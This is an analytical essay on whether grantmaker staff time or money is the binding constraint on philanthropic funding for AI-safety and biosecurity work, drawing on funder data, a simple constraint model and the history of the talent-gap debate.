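# Whether Staff or Money Limits Philanthropic Funding for Catastrophic-Risk Work

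## How does philanthropic money reach catastrophic-risk work, and what can hold it up?

Catastrophic-risk funding consists of donations meant to reduce the chance of global disasters, mainly from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered pathogens. The money pays for technical research on making AI systems safe, policy work, defences against new diseases, and courses and fellowships that bring people into these fields. Most of it comes from a few very rich donors, who seldom pick the recipients themselves and instead rely on grantmakers to find, investigate and recommend grants.

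Since about 2015, people in the field have argued over whether a lack of money or a lack of people holds back catastrophic-risk work. In September 2026 the largest funder, Coefficient Giving, said in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that staff time was the main thing preventing it from scaling its impact. Coefficient was hiring at the time, so it had a reason to stress the point, though the claim may still be right. Checking it requires knowing who holds the money, how a grant is made, and what it means for one input to limit the rest.

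### The funders and their size

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is a convenient list of the funders. Manifund is itself a small funder, a platform where donors back public proposals, and it describes many of the bulletin's numbers as best guesses from public information.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and Good Ventures, the foundation that Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz started in 2011. Good Ventures remains its chief donor. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Luke Muehlhauser, a managing director at Coefficient, expected about $1 billion of Good Ventures money to go into AI grants in 2026. Other donors now matter more, since the money Coefficient directs for them more than doubled in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*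 (2026).

Longview Philanthropy mainly advises people who give at least $1 million a year. Its staff design giving strategies for these donors, recommend grants for them to make and run private funds. Longview also has a fund open to anyone, the Emerging Challenges Fund, which took in $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025, according to *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*. Longview is now closing that fund, according to Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

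The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) started in 2019 and distributes money from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Part-time recommenders choose the grants. Moskovitz joined as a second donor in 2026. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, about 86 percent of the money SFF recommended in 2025 went to AI and 7 percent to biosecurity.

For years, individuals with small projects usually applied first to the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF). It began in 2017 within the Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that promotes evidence-based giving, and gave around $5–6 million a year until 2024. Its managers decided to step back in August 2026 and announced the fund's closure in *Closing the LTFF*. The fund still had about $3.7 million to spend, so it did not close for lack of money. Manifund attributes the closure partly to institutional friction over grants to individuals, companies and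 policy-related work. EA Funds, which housed the LTFF, opened a successor, the Transformative AI Fund, with a new full-time head.

Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, and Astralis, a British one with a Swedish sister foundation, have each grown, with about $100 million planned for 2026. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and takes none from the major AI companies. Two newer channels need very few staff. Lightcone Commons asks part-time evaluators to advise several donors at once, and one former investment manager runs the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), a multi-donor fund. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, has only begun to make grants in this area.

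| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Staff (full-time equivalent) | How it finds grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | 75 | Mostly own research; some open calls |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | 3 | No application route |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | 18 | Own research; occasional calls |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | 11 | Own research |
| Astralis | no figure | $100M | 12 | Takes no unsolicited requests |
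| SFF | $35M | $64M | 10 | Open applications |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M | 2 | Open applications |
| AISTOF | about $15M | $40M | 1 | No open application |
| Transformative AI Fund (formerly LTFF) | $1.2M | $4M | 1 | Open applications |

These are Manifund's estimates for AI safety alone, and they count some money twice where one funder gives through another. Adding four smaller funders from the bulletin would raise the 2026 total by about $49 million, to around $1.85 billion. Coefficient accounts for a little over half of that, down from about 70% of the 2025 giving for which Manifund has a figure. Coefficient is also a large funder of biosecurity, which these estimates exclude, and had committed more than $150 million to it in 2026 by September.

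The field depends on Moskovitz's money more than Coefficient's share of funding decisions suggests. He supplied $29 million of the $63 million that SFF recommended in its main 2026 round, and he pledged about $5 million to the first round at Lightcone Commons. A project that Coefficient's staff reject can therefore still receive his money through these programs, where other people make the decisions.

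### A grant from first contact to renewal

Some grants begin with an application, and others begin with a grantmaker looking for someone to fund. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* gives the fullest account of the work, based on interviews with grantmakers. It is a careers guide whose writer used to work at Coefficient, the primary funder of 80,000 Hours, so its enthusiasm for the job is less reliable than its description of the tasks. According to the guide, grantmakers spend much of their time searching for people. They go to conferences, publish requests for proposals (public notices of what a funder would like to support), and read new work so they can ask its authors what they would do with a million dollars.

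When a grant starts with an application, the applicant does the first work, which can be quick. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that also gives small grants, estimates that its form for grants of up to $20,000 takes 15 minutes. The work then shifts to the funder, and a single request for proposals can bring in 500 projects.

Next, the grantmaker investigates whether the idea would matter if it worked and whether this team could make it work. Cost-effectiveness calculations play a smaller part in AI safety than in fields such as global health, and most decisions rest on experience, comparison with earlier grants and discussion with colleagues. Because applicants have an interest in looking good, the grantmaker also speaks to their former co-workers and to neutral experts. These conversations take time from people outside the funder too, often senior researchers whom the field would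 like to see doing research. One grantmaker told 80,000 Hours that he looks for whatever fact would make him say no the fastest, which leaves him more time for the strongest proposals.

If the grantmaker still expects to say yes, they settle the terms. They may offer unrestricted money, pay for only one part of the plan, or promise a second instalment if the group meets a milestone. They then write a case for whoever approves the grant. To save time, Coefficient Giving changed its process so that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from one person besides the investigator. Coefficient highlights one grant that it approved 12 days after the first conversation, an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute. Funders highlight such cases because they are unusually quick. For its open calls on training and events, Coefficient promises a decision within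 three months. When a donor approves grants personally, the grantmaker usually has to explain more, because the donor knows less about the field and cares more about whether a project is exciting.

Operations staff handle payment, but outsiders often leave them out when counting grantmakers. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI teams, and 75 after adding a share of the staff in operations, communications and donor relations. Funders can also pay grants long after approving them. By late September 2026, the OpenAI Foundation had approved more than $750 million in grant agreements across all its programmes and paid out nearly $200 million, according to figures Manifund takes from the trade publication *Inside Philanthropy*. Comparisons of yearly giving often confuse amounts approved with amounts paid, and counting all of a three-year grant in the year it was approved inflates that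 year's total.

After paying a grant, the grantmaker stays in touch with the grantee, anywhere from once a year to every other week. At the end of the term the grantee asks for more money, and the grantmaker decides again, now with the grantee's record to consider. Renewals can be very large relative to the effort they take. Coefficient renewed its support of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, with $68 million over three years, more than twice what it had given in the previous four years. Refusing a renewal is harder than refusing a new applicant, since people may lose their jobs. Some grantmakers told 80,000 Hours that grantees had been shocked by a refusal because earlier warnings had been too soft.

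### Passive and active grantmaking

Passive grantmaking means assessing the proposals that applicants send in. Much of the work goes into proposals that funders reject. For example, grantmaking.ai, a scheme housed at Manifund, gave $1 million to 33 projects in the summer of 2026 after receiving 581 applications, about 18 for each grant.

In active grantmaking, the funder identifies a missing project, recruits someone to run it and funds the project. Julian Hazell, then a grantmaker at Coefficient, noticed that fellowships had a good record in AI safety and thought that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, could run one on practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, and 80,000 Hours reports that his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead. Coefficient has since expanded this approach with Project Tailwind, a call for founders that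 includes a list of organisations Coefficient wants to exist.

Funders in this field give most of their money without a general application process. The six funders in the bulletin that accept general applications expect to give about $142 million in 2026, under 8 percent of the total. That figure leaves out Coefficient's open calls on particular subjects, so the true share awarded through applications is higher, but a newcomer with a good plan and no contacts still has few ways to get funding.

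Muehlhauser writes that strategy work and headhunting take far more staff capacity per dollar than other grantmaking, and that Coefficient closed a request for proposals to do more of both. Its staff shortage therefore results partly from its choice of work. The same staff could move more dollars by reading applications and renewing old grants. Coefficient has decided that filling gaps nobody applies to fill is worth more, but its staff being busy doesn't show whether that decision is correct.

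### A model with three limits

A binding constraint is the input whose shortage sets the present level of output, so that more of it raises output and more of the others does not. For a fund, a crude version fits on one line:

yearly giving = the smallest of M, n × k × s, and V

Here M is the money available for the year, n is the number of grantmakers, k is the number of grants each one completes a year, and s is the average grant size. The staff can handle grants worth n × k × s. V is the total value of projects above the funding bar, which is the minimum expected good per dollar that the funder requires of a grant.

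Take an invented fund with $300 million and ten grantmakers, each of whom completes 12 grants a year averaging $1.5 million. The staff can handle $180 million. Projects worth $240 million lie above the bar. The fund gives $180 million, and $120 million stays in the bank. A new donor with another $100 million would change nothing. New grantmakers would, for a while:

| Grantmakers | Staff can handle | Projects above the bar | Fund gives | Gain from the last hire |
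|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $180M | $240M | $180M | – |
| 11 | $198M | $240M | $198M | $18M |
| 12 | $216M | $240M | $216M | $18M |
| 13 | $234M | $240M | $234M | $18M |
| 14 | $252M | $240M | $240M | $6M |
| 15 | $270M | $240M | $240M | $0 |

The fourth hire adds only $6 million in grants because the projects run out, and a fifth adds nothing. The fund could also reach $240 million without hiring anyone, by raising its average grant from $1.5 million to $2 million. A fund that says it is short of staff may therefore be able to solve the problem without hiring.

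Larger grants help only if the recipients can use them. EA Funds' *Grantmaking approach* discusses this limit as room for more funding, meaning the additional money an organisation could spend before the good done per dollar falls below the bar. Many projects could make good use of one more dollar but not ten million, perhaps because they cannot hire fast enough. If the invented fund's 120 grantees already have no room for more funding, the increase to $2 million each pays for work below the bar, and the apparent gain is not real.

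Funders choose how high to set the bar, and V changes with it. According to 80,000 Hours, Coefficient aims for each dollar to help people at least 2,000 times as much as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. A lower bar would let more projects qualify. Funders have a reason to keep it high, since money they save now may fund something better later. But when a fund reports a shortage of good projects, that shortage depends partly on where the fund set its bar.

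The model also treats V as independent of n, but in active grantmaking, staff help create the projects they fund. Suppose that each new hire handles the usual load and also generates $10 million of new projects. The fourth, fifth and sixth hires then each add the full $18 million. The seventh adds only $12 million, because the fund's $300 million runs out and money becomes the limit. This overstates what the hires add, because founding projects takes time away from ordinary grants and so lowers k. Still, one modest change of assumption means that the first hire to add less than $18 million is the seventh rather than the fourth. Disputes about staffing often depend on this assumption without anyone stating it.

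The amount of money a funder gives is an imperfect measure of the good it does. Coefficient Giving calls its totals a proxy and says it puts impact first where the two conflict. A sensible fund makes its best grants first, so the $18 million that an eleventh grantmaker adds will on average do less good than the $18 million that each of the first ten moves. Some of that added money may do no good if another funder would have paid for the same project anyway, a risk that EA Funds discusses as replaceability.

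### How to tell which constraint binds

Development economists have faced a version of this problem. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) objected to giving governments long lists of reforms, because a government can carry out only a few and most would make little difference while something else held the economy back. They proposed finding the most binding constraint and working on that. In their model, each distortion in an economy has a multiplier, which is the direct gain from easing it slightly, and they advise starting with the distortion that has the largest. Economists call this kind of gain a shadow price. In the invented fund, the shadow price of the eleventh grantmaker is $18 million a year and that of extra money is zero.

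Their comparison of Brazil and El Salvador shows why the quantity of an input is a poor guide to whether it limits growth. Both countries saved and invested little in the 1990s, and both had little schooling by Latin American standards. Savings were expensive in Brazil, where the overnight interest rate exceeded 30 percent after inflation in 1998, and the country had borrowed abroad about as much as lenders would allow. El Salvador had some of the lowest interest rates in the region, and its banks were lending to firms in neighbouring countries because they lacked borrowers at home. When Salvadorans abroad began to send back far more money, investment hardly changed. Low savings held back growth in Brazil but not in El Salvador, which lacked investments worth making.

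*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) explains how to carry out such a diagnosis and provides four tests for a binding constraint. In *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, Santos and Hani apply the tests to shortages of skilled workers, the closest parallel in economics to a shortage of grantmakers. They insist that skills are the binding constraint only if they are scarcer than the inputs that go with them. For a funder, this means running each test on money and projects too.

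| Test | If grantmakers are scarce | If money is scarce | If projects are scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scarce input has a high price | Funders bid up grantmakers' pay, or good proposals wait unread | Funders raise their bars and turn down work they rate highly | Funders compete for the same founders |
| Output rises with supply | Giving rises once new hires settle in | Giving rises when a donor adds money, with the same staff | Giving rises when new organisations appear |
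| People try to get round the shortage | Funders shorten investigations and lend out their authority to decide | Grantees court new donors and share costs | Funders recruit founders themselves |
| Those who need little of it thrive | Big renewals outgrow small first grants | Cheap projects outgrow costly ones | Funders with large existing grantees outgrow those that back newcomers |

The price test is the hardest to use here. In the invented fund, one more grantmaker lets $18 million go out each year, so in theory the fund should be willing to pay many times an ordinary salary. Observed prices are far lower. Lightcone Commons charges donors 2 percent on top of grants to pay its evaluators, or about $900,000 on the $45 million it expects to distribute, shared among some fifteen people, and it lowers the rate for large donors. Either higher pay would not attract more people whom funders trust,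 or funders privately value the marginal grants less than the talk of shortage suggests. A shortage at a nonprofit may also show up as delays rather than higher salaries, in which case delays are the better evidence.

SFF offers something close to an experiment for the second test. In 2025 it recommended $34.3 million across 88 grants. With Moskovitz as a second donor, its main round in 2026 recommended $63.1 million across 115 grants, more than twice the top of its own forecast. Tallinn's part was $34.1 million, so the new donor's money accounts for nearly all of the increase. The average grant rose by about 40 percent and the number of grants by about 30 percent. This suggests that money had been the main limit on SFF's grantmaking, though the same may not be true of Coefficient. The inference is uncertain because SFF also changed its tracks and recommenders in 2026, and its chief executive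 conceded that the round had caused confusion and delays.

Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt, may illustrate the opposite case. The head of its AI safety programme left in July 2026, and its website names no successor. Two calls for proposals had decisions due that summer, but by 1 November Schmidt had announced no recipients from either. Manifund reports the departure and the lack of announcements without connecting them. A staff constraint could cause a small programme to fall behind after losing its leader, but a slow university contract would look the same from outside.

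Funders have tried several ways to get around a shortage of grantmakers. Coefficient has shortened its investigations and handed a programme of career grants to BlueDot. SFF gives around 40 people budgets from which they can approve quick grants. Such arrangements also have other benefits, such as speed and variety of judgement, so when a funder adopts them is stronger evidence of a shortage than the fact that it uses them. A funder that adopts them just as its money outgrows its staff is probably responding to the shortage.

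Santos and Hani call the fourth test "Camels and Hippos", because a visitor who saw camels but no hippos in a desert could guess that water was scarce. Similarly, if staff time is scarce, grants that need little of it per dollar should flourish. They have, as most of the grants over $20 million that Coefficient has ever made for catastrophic risks date from 2026. The LTFF, whose grants typically ran from $10,000 to $150,000, shrank and then closed. BlueDot is a partial exception. With a small team, it made some 1,250 grants averaging about $7,000 in the first ten months of 2026, and took an average of five days to decide on the smallest. Small grants can evidently multiply where the funder is willing to review each one briefly. Large renewals would also be common if new projects were the scarce input, as the last row of the table shows.

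Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, reviews the method and explains the Bayesian logic that links its tests. A symptom is evidence for a constraint only to the extent that it would be rarer without that constraint. As an invented example, suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that staff is the binding constraint at a certain fund. Suppose also that long queues of proposals appear at 90 percent of funds where staff is the binding constraint and at 60 percent of the others, where weak applications pile up anyway. Seeing a long queue should then raise the observer's estimate to only 60 percent. A queue of proposals that the fund's own staff rate above the bar would be much stronger evidence, but funders almost never publish one.

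Two of the criticisms that Lippolis collects also apply to philanthropy. One critic asks why a reformer should remove one constraint completely when it might be better to ease two by half. Easing two by half would waste effort in the strict three-limit model, but real funds can substitute one input for another, for instance by hiring one person and enlarging some grants. Other critics note that the framework works poorly when an input lacks both supply and demand. That concern has some force here. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* justifies the new fund with a bet that much money is coming and that the field has too few organisations for it. The people able to found those organisations are often the people funders would like to hire as grantmakers, so easing the shortage of either founders or grantmakers can worsen the other.

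## How has the judgement about money and talent changed since 2015?

The argument began within effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. Many early members planned to "earn to give", which means taking a well-paid job and donating much of the salary. In November 2015 Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, argued in its article *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* that too many of them were earning to give.

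Todd defines a talent gap as a case where adding a paid worker with a certain skill to a cause would produce much more progress than adding money equal to that worker's salary. This is looser than a binding constraint, because more money may still help. One test for a gap is to ask leaders in a field how much funding they would trade for a good hire. 80,000 Hours had asked four professors of biomedical research this question. The lowest answer was around £100,000 a year for an especially good researcher, and two professors named figures in the millions.

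Todd based his judgement about AI safety mostly on what funders were doing. Elon Musk had given $10 million through the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) added $1 million, which it estimated would cover the remaining good proposals. Todd also knew of billionaires who wanted to fund safety researchers but thought there were too few. He doubted that higher salaries would help much, because the training took years and few people were interested.

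Open Philanthropy's grant is the strongest part of this evidence, because a funder that might eventually give away $8 billion had found only $1 million worth of additional proposals to fund. But that amount depended on its funding bar, and Todd mentioned other funders who held back because they doubted that the research could make any progress.

Todd expected the imbalance between money and talent to grow. He estimated that donations from people earning to give would rise about tenfold within a couple of years, and that Open Philanthropy's grants would grow from tens of millions of dollars a year to hundreds of millions. He saw nothing that would increase the number of capable workers as quickly. He was right about Open Philanthropy, whose grants rose from around $30 million a year in 2014–15 to $200–300 million by 2017, according to a later count by 80,000 Hours. His tenfold forecast looks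 too high. In 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), 22 donors who were earning to give expected their combined donations to roughly triple in five years. They were only part of the group Todd had in mind, but they included most of the large donors to the movement's own support organisations.

### One gap or several

By 2018 Todd's claim had drawn a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. *“EA” doesn’t have a talent gap. Different causes have different gaps* argued that both sides were right, but about different causes, and gave rough estimates for each.

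| Cause | People missing | Money missing |
|---|---|---|
| Global poverty | About 10 | About $86 million |
| Animal welfare | More than 100 | Depends on whether one agrees with the main funder |
| AI | About 50 | Little |
| Organisations that support the movement | About 20 | Depends on whether one agrees with the main funder |

The author was least sure of the AI figure, and mainly counted jobs that existing organisations wanted to fill and charities that someone could found. These counts are small compared with the thousands of people whose careers the dispute concerns. The two entries that depend on the main funder have a separate problem. One person at Open Philanthropy led its animal welfare grants and also ran the movement's public fund for that cause. A charity he rated poorly could be desperate for money even though the cause looked well funded.

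The animal welfare row also contradicts Todd, who had named factory farming as the main exception to his argument because it had plenty of volunteers and no money to hire them. Lewis Bollard, the grantmaker in question, said in a 2017 interview that this had been true until about eighteen months earlier, when Open Philanthropy entered the field. One commenter suspected that the new talent gap was still largely a money problem, because animal charities paid badly even by nonprofit standards. If so, a charity's trouble hiring does not show whether it is short of talent or money. Another commenter objected to the AI row, pointing out that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small research group, worked on AI and was short of money.

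Todd agreed in the same discussion that needs differ by cause. He said 80,000 Hours usually meant only that, given the causes it ranked highest, people in the movement could generally do more good by working directly than by donating.

80,000 Hours went further in November 2018 with *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*, conceding that its own language had caused some of the confusion. It said that fields run short of specific skills and seldom of talent in general. AI safety, for example, needed machine learning researchers who understood the problem, people who could run a small nonprofit, and policy experts who could get influential government jobs. Very specific needs are hard to fill, so a talent gap may mean that most talented people cannot help with it. The organisation also accepted that a group could be short of both money and staff, or of neither if it instead lacked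 managers or a clear plan.

The same article explains why an employer with money may still be unable to end a staff shortage by raising pay. Suppose ten people earn the same salary and the employer must pay 10 percent more to attract an eleventh. Fairness requires the same raise for the other ten, so hiring the eleventh costs about twice the old salary. Shortages could also end quickly. Some posts that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier were attracting so many good applicants that employers could not tell which were best.

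### What a hire was worth

80,000 Hours had meanwhile been trying to measure the gap through surveys. The first, in August 2016, covered 16 organisations and asked mostly about hiring needs. Ten of them wanted generalist researchers, according to its *What skills are effective altruist organisations missing* (2017). The next two surveys asked organisations to put a monetary value on their staff.

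The respondents were 38 people in 2017 and 37 in 2018, most of whom filled in the form at a meeting of the movement's leaders in Oakland, California. Several worked at groups that study catastrophic risks, such as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Seven or eight each year came from Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours itself. In the 2018 version, the question was how much money the organisation would need today to make up for a typical recent hire being unable to work, there or anywhere else, for three years. 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) reports the answers from both years.

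| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Senior hire, median | $1 million | $3 million |
| Senior hire, mean | $8.2 million | $7.4 million |
| Senior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $500,000 to $19 million | $380,000 to $20 million |
| Junior hire, median | $250,000 | $450,000 |
| Junior hire, mean | $1.3 million | $1.05 million |
| Junior hire, 10th to 90th percentile | $30,000 to $1 million | $60,000 to $3.2 million |
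| Shortage of talent, mean rating from 0 to 4 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Shortage of funding, mean rating from 0 to 4 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

These sums are far larger than a nonprofit salary, but they are unstable. The median for senior staff tripled in a year while the mean fell, which can easily happen when only about 25 people answer and their answers differ fiftyfold. In the first report of the 2017 results, removing one respondent cut the mean for senior staff from $7.6 million to $3.6 million. The wording of the question also changed slightly between the two years.

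Other questions showed a smaller gap between talent and money than the prices suggest. According to 80,000 Hours, the 2017 respondents thought on average that doubling their funding would let them do 36 percent more good, while doubling their pool of applicants would let them do 48 percent more.

The surveys also asked about the wider field. In the 2018 survey, 18 respondents estimated what Open Philanthropy should pay to add one more person who could get a job in a given role. The median was $2.5 million for a technical AI safety researcher and $950,000 for a policy researcher on catastrophic biological risks. For each role, the 90th percentile estimate was at least fifteen times the 10th.

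In 2019, 80,000 Hours published its doubts about the estimates in *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?*. It thought the estimates could easily be wrong, since most people had answered after a couple of minutes' thought. Losing a colleague is easier to picture than the many things an organisation might do with an extra million dollars. Leaders also had a reason to rate their own hires highly, and could easily forget the management time a departure would free up.

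Management time can also turn a small difference between candidates into a large one. In the article's invented example, each hire takes up $100,000 worth of a manager's time a year. One candidate produces $150,000 of value and the next produces $110,000. Subtracting the manager's time leaves $50,000 for the first and $10,000 for the second, so a 36 percent difference in output becomes a fivefold difference in net value. An organisation could therefore reasonably pay a lot to keep someone and still reject the next-best candidate. The survey also asked about existing staff. Replacing them would mean another search, so the answers included hiring costs that a new recruit would add rather than save.

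The most serious problem is that a leader's answer is the value of the hire divided by the value of another dollar to the same organisation, so it rises when the organisation needs money less. Suppose a researcher does as much good as $500,000 would do at a charity that badly needs it. If the researcher's own employer has so much money that its next dollar does only a tenth as much good, it should ask for $5 million for the same researcher. The survey's wording made this problem likely because it asked about donations to the respondent's own organisation, although some respondents may have considered passing surplus money on to others. 80,000 Hours concluded that leaders did value their recent hires highly, perhaps above six-figure annual donations, but advised readers not to rely on the exact numbers.

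Researchers still ask versions of the question. Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey* covered the value of different kinds of hire and had 25 respondents at a meeting of the movement's leaders. A shorter version, sent to a wider range of organisations, received only seven replies.

### The dispute over vetting

By early 2019, people who had taken the message about talent seriously were complaining that nobody would hire them. One rejected applicant's account became the most upvoted post on the forum. In *A naive analysis on if EA is Talent constrained*, the critic agent18 quotes the applicant's summary of what the movement seemed to be telling people: "we really, really need people working on these things."

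*EA is vetting-constrained*, a forum post from the same period, offered an explanation. The movement had billions of dollars and a surplus of capable people looking for work. The author, then anonymous, estimated that at least 10 to 20 young organisations would gladly use the money to employ them. The author knew at least five of the founders. Either these projects fell below the funders' standards or the funders lacked the staff to assess them. The author thought both were true but stressed the second.

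The evidence was anecdotal but fairly specific. One funder told a new organisation that the funder lacked the expertise to judge the project and relied on references instead. Another new organisation approached at least four funders, three of which deferred to the fourth. That funder promised a decision in November, postponed it to December and then until after the holidays, and said at one point that it lacked the capacity to review the application properly. The author also claimed that EA Funds was backing mostly safe, established groups. A commenter replied that the claim was based on grants from August 2018 and that the two rounds since had included newer projects.

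Grantmakers gave two rather different answers. The manager of the EA Meta Fund, which supported organisations that build up the effective altruism movement, had just run its first open application round. The fund received far fewer applications than expected, and the manager had time to spare. It accepted about a quarter of them. Another half were clearly below the bar, and the rest were borderline cases that it rejected after further investigation. The manager concluded that the fund needed to actively encourage projects, and reported a year later that it was still receiving only about 12 applications per round. This is good evidence against a vetting shortage at that fund, because a funder short of staff time would be unlikely to report having time to spare. However, the evidence comes from a field with few new projects, and the manager said that other fields were different.

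A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy partly agreed with the post but thought "vetting" was too narrow a word. Funders had already taken many of the easy opportunities, and the next grants each took more effort because the case was confusing, the people were unknown, an inexperienced team needed advice, or the plan needed a different focus. Applicants often had a vague idea and needed help turning it into a project and finding colleagues.

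In the three-limit model, this means k, the number of grants one grantmaker completes in a year, falls as the fund makes more grants. If a fund hired more staff, its giving could then rise by a smaller proportion than its headcount. The grantmaker suspected that lowering the bar would harm the world but could not easily explain why, so the critics' main point remains unanswered. One critic observed that how much vetting a funder needs depends on its standards, from none if they are very low to more than it can ever do if they are very high.

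Another commenter thought that hiring more grantmakers would help less than people expected, because the scarcest input was the time of the senior experts whom grantmakers consult. If so, each new grantmaker would increase the demand for that time. Someone else replied that venture capitalists back companies without being leading experts, and that funders in the movement already relied mainly on their impression of the founders.

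The author had stayed anonymous to protect projects that might need money from the funders being criticised. Other grant seekers have the same motive to keep quiet, so complaints about slow or mistaken funders are probably less common in public than in private. The author later came forward, and in 2021 reported seeing even more new initiatives and unspent money.

### The overhang of 2021

Between 2017 and 2019, Todd suspected that the supply of people was catching up with the money. But in July 2021, 80,000 Hours published new estimates in which he put the money committed to effective altruism at about $46 billion, up from about $10 billion in 2015. He concluded that the funding overhang (committed money that is large relative to the people and projects able to use it) had grown.

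Todd estimated the money available by combining published estimates of the biggest donors' wealth with rougher guesses for everyone else. Forbes had valued Dustin Moskovitz's fortune at $8 billion in 2015, and by 2021 it had grown to 2.6 times that. Todd put the combined wealth of Moskovitz and the founders of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that did not exist in 2015, at $39 billion, which implies about $18 billion for the FTX founders. To estimate the number of people, he started with Rethink Priorities' survey-based estimate of 6,500 active members of the movement in 2019, with a range of 4,700 to 10,000. He added about 14 percent for growth in 2020 to reach 7,400, of whom around 2,600 were highly committed.

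Todd warned that many of his figures were off the top of his head and that he had not checked them with the donors. He also noted that FTX could easily lose 80 percent of its value in a crash. The FTX founders had so far given only millions a year and had no foundation, so nobody could yet apply for a large part of the money in the supposed overhang.

He illustrated the idea with numbers he called "semi-made-up". He assumed that donors employ 30 percent of the people at $100,000 each, and that they can spend 2 percent of their capital each year indefinitely from its returns. The overhang is the difference between the funding available and the funding needed to pay those people.

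| | 2015 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $10 billion | $50 billion |
| People | 2,500 | 7,500 |
| Yearly income from capital | $200 million | $1,000 million |
| Yearly cost of employing 30 percent | $75 million | $225 million |
| Overhang | $125 million | $775 million |

Actual spending was far below the income in the last column. Todd estimated that the whole movement gave about $420 million a year, roughly 60 percent of it through Open Philanthropy. After 2017, Open Philanthropy chose to hold its giving steady for several years while it evaluated its results and built up its staff. The overhang therefore came partly from one funder's decision, which it attributed in part to limited staff capacity.

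Todd thought that the greatest need was for people who could think of large projects, run them or evaluate them for funding. He wrote that one more grantmaker or founder could easily make millions of dollars in grants possible. He would usually prefer a well-suited person for one of these roles to a new donor unless the donor gave more than $3 million a year, and often more than $10 million. These figures are his own intuitions and have the same weakness as the survey answers. He also estimated from 80,000 Hours' job board that there were about 240 suitable openings a year, mostly in support of such leaders, for perhaps 1,000 people at the start of their careers. The shortage of leaders limited the number of junior posts, which is why the field was turning applicants away despite needing more people.

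In the comments, Todd recalled an incubator for projects on long-term risks that had closed, partly because its organisers found too few potential founders. He was not certain he remembered the reasons correctly, but if he did, money and mentoring had not been enough to produce the founders it needed.

### After FTX

FTX collapsed in November 2022, which also ended the FTX Future Fund, its founders' new foundation. In 2023 the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) said it was short of money and appealed for donations, though a fund seeking donations has a reason to stress its need. The LTFF still had money when it closed in 2026, so whatever limited it in 2023 had changed by then.

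At the end of February 2024, Todd attended two conferences on catastrophic risks and had more than 25 one-on-one conversations, mostly with senior managers and researchers. He reported in *Updates on the EA catastrophic risk landscape* (Todd, 2024) that donors had less money than before, while the number of things to fund in AI safety had increased dramatically. He had spent nearly a decade urging people away from earning to give, but he now concluded that it had become more valuable over the previous couple of years, as had fundraising and starting new foundations.

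Todd did not name the people he spoke to, and many probably led organisations that depended on grants, so they had an interest in reporting that money was short. Todd had no obvious reason to reverse his best-known argument. A comment on his post by David Moss, a survey researcher, also fits the change in opinion. Moss said that leading organisations would devote many hours of valuable staff time to a joint survey but balk at a cost of about $10,000. He would benefit if they paid, but his account is hard to reconcile with leaders valuing a junior colleague at hundreds of thousands of dollars.

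People were still in short supply. Todd had heard that many junior people were entering AI safety, and he thought the main bottleneck might once again be mentoring and management. Several people he met also said the field still lacked people who could get practical things done. Forum users discussed this problem again in February 2026 in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, where Nick Laing asked whether organisations without the managers to absorb recruits needed more people or more jobs first.

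Open Philanthropy's limits mattered more once FTX was gone, because so much of the remaining money came through Open Philanthropy. Nuclear security, for example, received perhaps $30 million a year from all philanthropy. When asked why Open Philanthropy did not fund more of this work, Todd answered that small grants in a new area would take time that its staff could spend on larger grants elsewhere. A field could therefore lack money while its main funder lacked the staff to spend what it had. Another commenter replied to Todd that Open Philanthropy should then increase its capacity.

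Todd suggested that $1 billion in an independent foundation might be worth several times as much as the same sum added to Open Philanthropy. Robi Rahman objected that this could be true only if Open Philanthropy was choosing its grants very badly. Todd answered that $1 billion was about 5 percent of Open Philanthropy's capital, so a new foundation would need to find only one missed opportunity for every 20 grants Open Philanthropy made, provided those opportunities were twice as good as its marginal grants. He also thought a second large funder would improve decisions across the field and make careers in it less precarious.

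Another commenter, Jason, doubted that a new foundation could outperform Open Philanthropy so consistently with a much smaller staff budget. He added that Open Philanthropy would adjust its own giving, so some of the new money would only replace the old. Todd accepted both points in part. His estimate depends on a new funder having good grantmakers of its own, and many people thought such grantmakers were scarce.

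### A change in the projects

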